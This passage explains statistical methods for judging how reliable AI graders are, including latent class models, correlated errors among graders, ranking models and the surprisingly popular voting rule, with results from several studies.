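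Spencer builds on a result by the statistician John Uebersax that explains why such estimates are too low. Suppose that the graders do better than chance and that the truth affects their votes only through the class the model finds, as it did through appearance in the example above. Some truly bad items then belong to the "good" class, where graders pass most items, so the true false-pass rate must be at least as high as the estimated one. The same argument applies to false fails.

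This still leaves the direction of bias open, because bias also depends on how many items deserve each label, and the model can get that wrong too. Spencer's other example shows how much this can matter. Researchers gave 666 people three tests for hearing impairment and also had a definitive assessment, which found impairment in 42% of them. The model put the figure at 54%. Combining these figures with the published error rates gives each test's bias:

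| Test | Share it found impaired | Actual bias | Bias according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | +9 points | −3 points |
| 2 | 47% | +5 points | −7 points |
| 3 | 63% | +21 points | +9 points |

All three tests found too many people impaired, but the model has two of them finding too few.

AI graders can produce the same reversal. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, analyse 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled as toxic or not. Experts judged 65% of the responses toxic. The published vote patterns are enough to fit the three-grader model, which gives these error rates:

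| Grader | Toxic responses missed: model | Toxic responses missed: experts | False alarms: model | False alarms: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.4% | 20.5% | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.4% | 33.8% | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| Claude-2 | 57.1% | 65.5% | 10.6% | 13.7% |

The model also estimates that only 51% of the responses are toxic, which is much further below the experts' figure than sampling error in 1,000 items would explain. GPT-4 flagged 56%, which is five points too many by the model's estimate but nine points too few by the experts' labels. The graders' errors are far from independent here. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, whereas with independent errors they would all have missed only about 4.5%.

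### Models that allow dependent errors

Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that adding terms for correlated errors to the model can still produce biased estimates of accuracy and prevalence if the analyst chooses the wrong form of dependence. With few tests, the usual comparisons of fit may not distinguish the right form from the wrong one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a discussion of methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that ten or fewer tests are typically too few to distinguish two common forms, even though the two forms give substantially different error rates. According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd later found that having definitive results for a small share of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the choice of form.

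The same difficulty arises when an evaluator asks one AI grader about each item several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts on whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Seven AI models each judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts. The standard latent class model treats the ten verdicts as independent draws, so the number of passes follows a binomial distribution.

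The verdicts were far from independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, among items with the same right answer. Then N verdicts carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For Qwen3-8B, ρ was 0.71 on the easier half of the benchmark under the standard prompt, so ten verdicts were worth about 1.35 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.41.

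Correlation between a grader's repeated votes on the same answer makes a binomial model greatly overestimate the grader's accuracy. If a grader passed bad answers 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of it passing the same bad answer on all ten attempts would be about six in a million. The model therefore classifies an answer with ten passes in a row as good and estimates that the grader is highly accurate. Zhang and Martinez ran the model in 42 settings, one for each combination of grader, prompt and benchmark half. It underestimated the total error rate, α + β, in all 42, and its 95% intervals for the false-pass rate never contained the value computed from human labels.

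Their alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of passing. These probabilities follow one beta distribution for good items and another for bad ones, and a single extra parameter, ρ, sets how widely they spread. The model allows for bad answers that a grader nearly always passes, which were close to impossible under the earlier model. On the easier half of the benchmark, the new 95% intervals contained the true false-pass rate in 90% of settings, but they were about twelve times wider than the old ones, averaging 53 percentage points.

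The extra parameter requires more data, and Zhang and Martinez prove that four verdicts per item are not always enough. These two sets of values predict exactly the same distribution of passes:

| | Deserve to pass | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 50.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| Set B | 25.1% | 38.3% | 5.3% | 0.71 |

Under both sets, the grader passes 52.5% of items. That rate is 2.5 points too high in set A and about 27 points too high in set B. A fifth verdict per item would distinguish the two sets, and five verdicts are enough for almost all parameter values.

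That guarantee depends on the beta distributions. The counts of passes show only how passing probabilities vary across all the items together, so the model relies on the assumed shapes to separate the variation among good items from the variation among bad ones. The model also assumes that the grader passes good items more often than bad ones. This was false in seven settings on the harder half, where the graders did not see the reference answer, and the model ranked bad items above good ones. Strong correlation can make the estimates inaccurate even when the shapes are right. In simulations with ρ at 0.9 and ten verdicts per item, the model underestimated a true total error rate of 0.25 by 0.19 on average.

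### Bounds in place of estimates

Chen and colleagues drop independence altogether and ask what the votes still imply. The share of items with any voting pattern u is a mixture of its share among bad items, q₀(u), and its share among good items, q₁(u):

share(u) = (1 − T)q₀(u) + T q₁(u).

If q₀ and q₁ both equal the observed share, the equation holds for every T from 0 to 1. The graders' votes would then be unrelated to the truth, and no number of votes can rule this out. Assuming that good items receive at least as many passes as bad ones does not rule it out either, because that assumption allows the two to be equal.

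What does help is outside evidence that a grader has some minimum accuracy. In the toxicity example, let T be the share of toxic responses and m the share that a grader flags. Suppose that the grader catches at least a share a of toxic responses and clears at least a share b of harmless ones. It flags at least aT of all responses, so T can be no more than m/a. It flags at most T + (1 − T)(1 − b), which gives a lower limit:

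(m + b − 1)/b ≤ T ≤ m/a.

For GPT-4, m is 0.562, a is 0.795 and b is 0.871, so between 49.7% and 70.7% of the responses are toxic. The experts' figure of 65% falls within this range. Both a and b are estimates, and when Chen and colleagues replaced them with cautious lower limits, the range widened to 46.8–74.4%.

Bounds this wide can still prove a bias. Claude-2 flagged 27.2% of the responses, which is at least 19 points too few even on the cautious range. This holds however the graders' errors overlap. For GPT-4, the range includes both too many flags and too few, so the direction of any bias is unknown. The independence model did give a direction, but it was wrong. The minimum accuracies came from expert labels on the same 1,000 responses, so the example demonstrates the reasoning but doesn't save any labelling.

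The bounds also depend on what the evaluator stores. A record of how many graders flagged each response, without their names, gives a range of 34.8–73.1%, almost twice as wide as the range from GPT-4's own verdicts. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but not Claude-2, flagged 25% of the responses, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, but not GPT-4, flagged 1%. A count records both patterns as two votes, even though GPT-4 is by far the most accurate of the three graders.

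### Rankings and the reliability of graders

Evaluators who only want to know which AI system is better can make weaker assumptions. Suppose a grader passes a share α of bad outputs and fails a share β of good ones, and these error rates are the same for every system. Its pass rate for a system is then α + (1 − α − β)T, where T is the share of the system's outputs that are good. This rises with T as long as α + β is below one. A grader that passes 40% of system A's outputs and 55% of system B's has therefore ranked them correctly, apart from sampling error, even if both pass rates are badly biased. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this for pass-or-fail grading in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. A grader that favours outputs from its own model family does not have the same error rates for every system, so in practice they do not let graders score models from their own family.

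They also prove that with three or more score levels, even the ranking of the systems can be impossible to determine. Suppose a grader gives system A scores of 1, 2 and 3 on 20%, 60% and 20% of items, and gives system B the same scores on 30%, 40% and 30%. If the grader is too harsh and marks half of the outputs that deserve a 3 down to 2, the true averages are 2.2 for A and 2.3 for B. If it is too lenient and marks half of the outputs that deserve a 1 up to 2, they are 1.8 for A and 1.7 for B. Which system is better depends on the direction of the grader's bias, which cannot be inferred from the scores.

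Many rankings use comparisons between two answers, and here the graders' reliability matters as well. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate it together with the ranking. Each system i has a quality score sᵢ, and each grader k has a discrimination parameter γₖ. The probability that grader k prefers system i to system j is

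σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

In one experiment, γ was 3.5 for Kimi-K2-Thinking-Turbo and 0.05 for a distilled DeepSeek model. If two systems' scores differ by one, the Kimi model picks the higher-scoring system 97% of the time and the DeepSeek model 51%. The fitted ranking gives the DeepSeek model's near-random votes little weight. In simulations, a method that treated all graders alike produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores more often as comparisons increased, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

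Weighting also brought rankings closer to people's preferences. With ten AI graders on data from Chatbot Arena, the weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 without weights. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

The researchers caution that γ should be read as a measure of how strongly a grader's choices follow the fitted ranking, "not as a measure of objective correctness", and they leave shared biases to future work. If most graders favor longer outputs as well as better ones, the fitted scores will reward length too. A lone grader that ignored length would disagree with those scores, and the method would tend to give its votes less weight.

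## Measuring how far graders share the same errors

To detect a mistake that every grader makes, an evaluator needs reference labels, which are verdicts treated as correct, usually from experts or a majority of people. With labels for a few hundred items, the evaluator can mark each grader's verdicts right or wrong and check whether the graders fail on the same items. If they do so more often than independent graders would, a majority vote is less reliable than it would be with the same number of independent graders.

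### The effective number of votes

Two graders who are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of r, they are both wrong on 9% + 21% × r of items, where 21% is 0.3 × 0.7, the variance of each grader's errors. At r = 0.391, they are both wrong on about 17% of items, nearly double the rate for independent errors.

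Suppose k graders all have error variance v, and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

(v/k)(1 + (k − 1)r).

The average of n independent graders would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula used earlier to show how little one grader's repeated verdicts add also applies to different graders. Nine graders with a mean correlation of 0.391 are worth 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. As the number of graders grows, the result approaches 1/r, where r is the mean correlation, so at this correlation even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 2.56 independent votes.

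### What dependence does to the jury theorem

The effective number of votes describes how much the graders' average varies, but it does not determine whether their majority is right. Suppose there are two panels, and each grader on them is right on 67% of items overall. On panel A, each grader has an 85% chance of being right on 70% of the items and a 25% chance on the other 30%. On panel B, every grader is right on 40% of the items and has a 45% chance of being right on the other 60%. The graders don't copy one another, but their errors have a correlation of about one third on both panels because the same items mislead them all.

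| Graders | Majority correct if errors are independent | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 9 | 86% | 71% | 63% |
| 101 | above 99.9% | 70% | 49% |
| No limit | 100% | 70% | 40% |

Condorcet's theorem still holds within each type of item, so the majority of a very large panel is right on the items that most graders tend to get right and wrong on the others. On panel B, this makes the majority much less accurate than a single grader. The two panels have the same average accuracy and the same correlation between graders, so the evaluator also has to check the majority's verdicts against the labels to tell them apart.

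### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, made both measurements for nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, the better of two AI answers. Each item in the first three datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

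Kohli then simulated a panel of independent voters. The simulation used tables of how often each model gives each label when a particular label is correct, with separate tables for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. For each item, it drew every model's vote at random from the matching table, regardless of the other votes, and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated models make errors as often as the real ones and also do worse on disputed items, so if the real panel is less accurate than the simulated one, the difference reflects shared error beyond what these tables capture.

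| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single model | Majority of nine | Simulated independent panel | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 7.6 points |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 points |

On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

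The 51 failures also lean toward "contradiction". The panel wrongly gave that answer on 26 of them and missed a true contradiction on at most 14, so it overcounted contradictions by at least 12. The correlation between graders could not have revealed this lean, because it would be just as high if their shared errors were evenly split between lenient and strict. Some of the failures are debatable, because on 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the label that counted as correct. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's answer.

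Sorting the items by how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Sorting them more finely, into ten levels, raised this to 13.5%, and between 66% and 87% remained unexplained across the datasets. However, human disagreement measures what is hard for people, so a sentence that confuses every model but no person counts as easy. Part of what Kohli calls correlation could therefore be difficulty that only models have, though a developer who relies on the majority vote gets the same wrong answers either way.

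Choosing models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. A panel with the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes. Rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the models' answers changed almost nothing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

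More complex ways of combining the votes also failed. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independent errors, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below a simple majority vote. Weighting each model by its accuracy on labelled items scored 72.2%. The best result from any stable method was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid and Skene's method closed 10.5% of the shortfall. A method that used the correlations closed 20.6% on RewardBench but made the results on AlphaNLI worse.

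In Kohli's figures, giving all the weight to the best single model would have closed 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. That is a weighting scheme, so the figures seem to contradict Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can recover the missing information. Evaluators need labels to identify the best model, but they also need them to calculate the accuracy weights. It may therefore be better to use labels to choose one grader than to reweight all nine.

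Computing the effective number of votes also requires labels, although Kohli found that the estimate stabilizes after 200 to 300 items. The human raters weren't fully independent either. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison probably favors the human raters, because the label treated as correct is the majority view of the same people. If most of them made the same mistake, it was counted as correct, and any model that avoided it was marked wrong.

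### Agreement with each other and agreement with people

A majority label hides how much people differ, which matters most on subjective questions. If two people often disagree about an answer, it is unreasonable to expect an AI grader to agree with both. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) therefore compared three correlations: between pairs of AI graders, between pairs of people, and between an AI grader and a person. They tested 42 AI graders, including 27 adapted versions of existing models, on two benchmarks in Indian languages. They could make the full comparison for five models on 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life, because three people had rated each answer separately.

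| Criterion | Two AI graders | Two people | AI grader and person | Last figure as share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the AI graders agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreed much less with people. Random error alone cannot produce this pattern. If AI graders and people were all responding to the same quality, each with independent noise, the correlation between an AI grader and a person would be the geometric mean of the correlation between two AI graders and the correlation between two people. For linguistic acceptability that is √(0.356 × 0.357), or about 0.36, but the observed correlation was 0.207. The ratio of observed to expected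 correlation, 0.58, estimates how closely the judgments AI graders share match the judgments people share. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality, which concerns whether an answer meets requirements a reader can check.

The researchers also express the comparison as an angle. They subtract each grader's average from its scores and treat the results as a vector with one dimension per item. The cosine of the angle between two graders' vectors equals the correlation between their scores, so graders with the same pattern are 0° apart and graders with uncorrelated scores are 90° apart. For a human baseline, the researchers measure the angle between one person's scores and the average of the other two. They then measure the angle between AI graders' scores and the same two-person average. The AI graders were further from that average than the held-out person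 was, by 11.0° on linguistic acceptability, 9.3° on hallucinations and 4.3° on task quality.

Averaging several AI graders reduces their individual noise but not the errors they share. On task quality, an average of two graders was closer to the human scores than the held-out person was. On linguistic acceptability, an average of all five was still 67.6° away, compared with 64.4° for the person, and the researchers estimate that an average of unlimited similar graders would still be 66.5° away. For hallucinations, the estimated limit is 64.6°, compared with 63.8° for the person. The gaps between these limits and the person's results are small and depend on extrapolating from panels of one to five graders, so they are weaker evidence than the correlations.

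The comparison between subjective and checkable criteria also includes only one checkable criterion. The subjective criterion is not purely a matter of taste, since whether an answer contains an invented fact has a right answer that human raters can miss. The results also varied widely by language. The AI graders' agreement with each other exceeded their agreement with people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

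On the second benchmark, which covers health advice, the AI graders' agreement beyond chance was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. But the human ratings on this benchmark came from a merged pool, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from disagreement among the people.

Correlations and angles don't detect general leniency, a common kind of bias, because both calculations subtract the average first. A grader that adds a point to every score still has a correlation of 1 with an accurate grader. The test can show that AI graders reward different things than people do, but detecting leniency requires comparing the average scores.

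### Treating consensus as the truth

An evaluator without labels might still try to correct each grader by moving its judgements closer to those of the others. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Elo ratings, in which an AI system's rating rises when a grader prefers its answer and falls when the grader prefers its opponent's. UDA uses a small neural network to adjust the size of each rating change and soften the verdict behind it. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the grader's own answer to the same question, which helps it detect graders that favour themselves. Its training target is the average of all the graders' unadjusted ratings.

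The researchers had ten models answer 500 questions and judge each other's answers, then tested the trained network on 100 new questions with human preference labels. The standard deviation of the ratings across graders fell 63.4%, from 194 to 71, and the graders' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Each correlation covers only ten models, but in this case consensus was a useful guide to human preferences.

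It probably worked because the graders' biases conflicted. Self-preference makes each model favour different answers, and some of the ten even underrated their own, so the average cancelled much of the bias. The average of the unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than the graders' average after UDA. Someone with access to all ten graders would have done better on this measure by averaging their ratings without UDA. UDA is more useful for improving an individual grader's ratings.

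The paper's theoretical argument treats the correction as moving each grader's bias part of the way towards the group's average bias. This cannot increase the sum of the biases' absolute sizes. Suppose four graders have biases of +3, +3, +3 and −1. The absolute sizes add up to 10, and the average bias is +2. If all four move to the average, the sum falls to 8, but the average bias is still +2, and the most accurate grader has gone from −1 to +2. If all the biases had the same sign, the sum would not fall either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce a bias that most graders share, such as a preference for wordy answers.

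One of their own experiments shows that scores can agree more across graders while matching human ratings less. The researchers removed the inputs that compare each answer with the grader's own and trained the network again. The standard deviation across graders fell slightly further, to 66, but the correlation with the human ratings dropped to 0.510, well below its level before any correction. They call this a "false consensus", and without the human labels it would have looked like an improvement.

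### When a grader does worse than chance

Random errors can lower a grader's accuracy to chance, but not reliably below it. On a choice between two answers shown in both orders, a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to quality will be right half the time on average. If a grader is right only 35% of the time over a very large number of comparisons, reversing its verdicts would make it right 65% of the time, so it must be responding to something related to quality, but in the wrong direction. A preference for long answers would have this effect if the better answers tended to be short. Accuracy below chance on one type of item doesn't show that the grader would do as badly on others, and a benchmark built to mislead graders can easily produce it.

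Scores this low occur in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence, and that researcher's preference is the reference label. Other researchers' scores agreed with the label 77% of the time, while 19 AI models agreed with it from about 41% to 60% of the time.

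The lowest of these scores are compatible with guessing. Over 92 independent pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. To be significantly below chance in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a model would have to score 36 or fewer out of 92, or 39%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring that low would have been more than one in three. Only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored outside the range that the researchers attribute to chance.

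Even the 39% threshold is too high, because the pairs are not independent. They come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so misjudging one proposal can lower a model's score by several points. If the 92 pairs carried only as much information as 50 independent pairs, guessers' scores would range from about 36% to 64%.

Ninety-two pairs are therefore enough to detect only a very large reversal. It would take about 240 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model whose true accuracy is 41% from one that guesses, and about 780 if its true accuracy were 45%.

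More pairs would not settle whether the model or the label is wrong. Random mistakes in the labels pull every score towards 50%, so they can hide a reversal but cannot create one, though a bias shared by the researchers could. All ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field, and they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids relying on experts' opinions by scoring how efficiently a model designs experiments to solve a set problem. On that test the best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human experts to reach the same results. The task is different, so this does not contradict the low scores on TASTE, but it shows that matching experts' preferences is only one way to measure research judgement.

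Baig and colleagues found more direct evidence of a systematic error by looking at the reasons the models gave. Each proposal responded to a research question, and the instructions told graders not to focus on how well it answered that question. When two proposals shared a question, the models' explanations suggested that how well they answered it drove the choice 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on pairs that shared one by 17 percentage points, but the benchmark has only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs per model.

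## Asking graders to predict one another's votes

Reference labels can reveal when the majority is wrong, but they are expensive and may themselves be wrong. A cheaper option is to also ask each grader what share of the other graders will call the answer correct. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the verdict that gets more votes than the graders predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer. Suppose 60% of graders call an AI system's answer correct, but on average they predicted that 75% would. "Incorrect" then has 40% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the rule overturns the majority.

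### Why the surprise points to the right answer

Suppose an AI system gives a convincing answer. If the answer is right, 90% of graders will call it correct, and if it is wrong, 60% will. The graders know both rates, and they know that four in seven such answers are right, but they don't know whether this one is. By Bayes' rule, a grader who judges it correct should put the chance that it is right at two thirds, and so should predict that ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60% = 80% of the others will call it correct. A grader who judges it incorrect should put that chance at one quarter and predict that 67.5% will call it correct.

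| | If the answer is wrong | If the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Graders who call it correct | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 75% | 79% |
| Majority verdict | "correct" | "correct" |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | "incorrect" | "correct" |

Each prediction is a mixture of 60% and 90%, so it falls between them, while the actual vote is at one end.

Prelec and colleagues prove the general result for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of people who vote for the right answer, and q the share who would vote for that answer if it were wrong. In the first column above, the right verdict is "incorrect", p is 40% and q is 10%. People who vote for an answer think it more likely than people who vote against it do, so votes for an answer are evidence for it, and p is greater than q. Someone who gives the right answer a probability of c predicts that its share of the vote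 will be cp + (1 − c)q, which is below p unless c is 1. So the average prediction of the right answer's share is too low, unless everyone votes for it.

The proof assumes an unlimited number of honest respondents who apply Bayes' rule, have conditionally independent evidence, and know how the votes would split under each possible answer. Unlike the models that use only verdicts, it allows the majority to be wrong, because the voting rates that graders are assumed to know already reflect how misleading an item looks. With more than two answers, several may receive a larger share of the votes than predicted, so the researchers use a more complicated formula with an extra assumption about who is most confident in the truth.

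Asking graders how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict one another's votes. Prelec and colleagues construct two examples, one asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and the other whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In both, two thirds of ideal respondents vote yes with 67% confidence, and the rest vote no with 83% confidence. The votes and confidences are therefore the same, even though the right answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia. The predictions differ, with an average predicted yes vote of 81% for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia.

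Real people behave roughly as the theory requires on the Philadelphia question. When the researchers asked it, people who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who voted no expected to be in the minority. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that Philadelphia is bigger and more famous, so they can see why others will get it wrong, whereas people who have never heard of Harrisburg have no reason to expect disagreement. More generally, people tend to think that others share their view (the false consensus effect). According to *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), this is consistent with people treating their own answer as an informative sample of one, as the graders in the example do.

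### The Bayesian truth serum

The idea comes from Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, which addresses a different problem: how to reward people for honesty when nobody can check their answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The answer earns

log(share who gave it / share predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions. In the example above, if the AI system's answer is wrong, "incorrect" earns 0.50 and "correct" earns −0.22, using natural logarithms. Prelec shows that honest answers maximise a respondent's expected score, even for someone who expects to be in the minority. This holds when the others are honest too. The 2004 paper uses surprising popularity as an incentive, and the 2017 paper uses it as evidence about which answer is true.

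### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items:

| Question | Respondents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state capital? | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 people from MIT, in separate studies | 50 per study |
| Is this general-knowledge statement true? | 39 online workers | 80 |
| Is this skin lesion benign or malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
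| Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals, in separate studies | 90 per study |

The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so rarely changed the result. On the items where respondents also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

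These question sets contained unusually many majority errors for the rule to correct. Every state-capital item named the state's largest city, which people often mistake for the capital. The researchers also chose general-knowledge items so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in pilot studies. The rule's benefit is harder to detect when majorities are usually right. In simulations with ideal respondents, the majority was right 86% of the time, and a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents found a significant advantage for the rule only 39% of the time.

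### Where the rule fails

The rule finds the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, so it can't help if nobody has evidence that the convincing answer is wrong. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec contrasts the usual view of crowd errors as noise with a view in which some evidence is widely known and some is "concentrated in small groups". The rule is designed for the second case. If every grader is misled by the same confident tone and no one suspects it, no small group has the evidence the rule needs.

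Some prediction errors do more damage than others. Prelec and colleagues point out that the rule still works if people consider only the world they think is more likely. In the example, graders would then predict either 90% or 60%, and the rule would still choose correctly in both columns. People who find the question too hard and answer 50% push the result towards the majority. If two thirds of the graders did this when the AI system's answer was wrong, the average prediction would fall from 75% to 58%, below the actual 60%, and the rule would not correct the majority's mistake. Predictions that are too high are worse, because they can overturn a correct majority. When the answer is right, the average prediction is 79% and the actual vote is 90%, so overestimating by 12 points would make the rule choose the wrong answer.

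Graders can also manipulate the result. A grader who wants "correct" to win can vote for it and predict that nobody else will. If a fifth of the graders did this when the answer was wrong, the average prediction would fall to 59% and "correct" would win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to the Bayesian truth serum. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) develops a different voting mechanism for people who act strategically, because the original theorem assumes that they don't.

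### Tests with AI graders

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to grading practice. Panels of four AI models chose the better of two AI answers on 56,380 items from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between answers. The researchers calculated how often one model chose an answer when another did, and used that rate as the second model's prediction about the first, rather than asking the models for predictions.

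They argue that the surprisingly popular rule has less systematic bias to exploit in AI panels than in human crowds. They also prove that, if graders err independently and none does worse than chance, the right answer has a larger expected lead under majority voting than under this rule. In a simulation with two options, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the rule 79.9%.

Their real data are more favourable to the rule than this suggests. On UltraFeedback, the rule beat majority voting in 15 of 16 panels, by an average of 1.5 percentage points across all 16. It lost in all 16 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 12 of 16 on predicting whether mothers in India would listen to a health message. The gains may come partly from position bias, because the rule discounts votes that are predictable, such as those of a model that usually picks the first option. GPT-3.5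 Turbo chose the first option 76% of the time on the health data, and Ai and colleagues also observed position bias among the weaker models on UltraFeedback. The average gain on UltraFeedback was 2.1 points in panels with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.9 in panels where GPT-4o took its place. Some of the gain may also come from two-against-two ties, which majority voting settled at random.

Predictions calculated in this way depend only on a model's verdict and its usual pattern of agreement with the other models. A model that identifies a particular answer as misleading therefore cannot convey a prediction that the others will misjudge it, and the Philadelphia example relies on predictions of that kind.

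In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, to answer yes/no or true/false questions and, separately, to predict what percentage of language models would give each answer. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The questions came from four sets: 100 on facts, 100 on common sense, 100 on future events, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

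The rule gave no consistent improvement, and on the future events it did no better than chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time, so the rule itself was right only 20% of the time. According to an appendix, the rule produced large gains on this set, but the results for individual models, between 8% and 29%, support the main text.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the models lack a minority that knows the truth and foresees the majority's mistake. They also found that models predicted the vote much better than they identified the truth. Accurate predictions alone don't help the rule, because if every model predicted the actual vote exactly, no answer would be more popular than expected. The rule needs respondents who know how the vote would go if each answer were correct, but are unsure which answer is correct.

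The original rule also assumes a large group. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combined marks from only three AI models, so it treated its results with a variant of the rule as exploratory. The variant averages the models' predictions and chooses the mark with the most predicted support, whereas the original rule looks for the mark that gets more support than predicted.

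No published experiment seems to have asked human raters of AI outputs to predict one another's verdicts. Human raters would be a more natural test than AI panels because they differ more in what they know. For example, a programmer who spots a subtle bug can often guess that other raters will miss it.

### Can copies of one model predict each other?

An evaluator could sample many verdicts from one model and treat each as a separate grader's vote. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, argue that these copies of the model can meet the theory's requirements. A single copy can't observe how often the model gives each answer, so its own answer is evidence of what the others will answer. However, the copies all draw on the same belief. If that belief is wrong, an informed minority can arise only when some copies happen to reason to the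 correct answer.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested the rule on repeated answers from single models. Across 19 combinations of model and question set, it scored higher than majority voting in nine, lower in nine and the same in one.

Copies of a model may be more useful for detecting when it departs from its own belief. Mytsyk and colleagues trained a model with the Bayesian truth serum as its reward, using a group of its own responses as the crowd. The model answered true/false questions while a user pressed a view, and with each answer it also predicted how the group would answer. Under this pressure, training reduced how often the model changed its answer from 23% to 4% and raised its accuracy from 80% to 93%, without using any correct answers in the reward.

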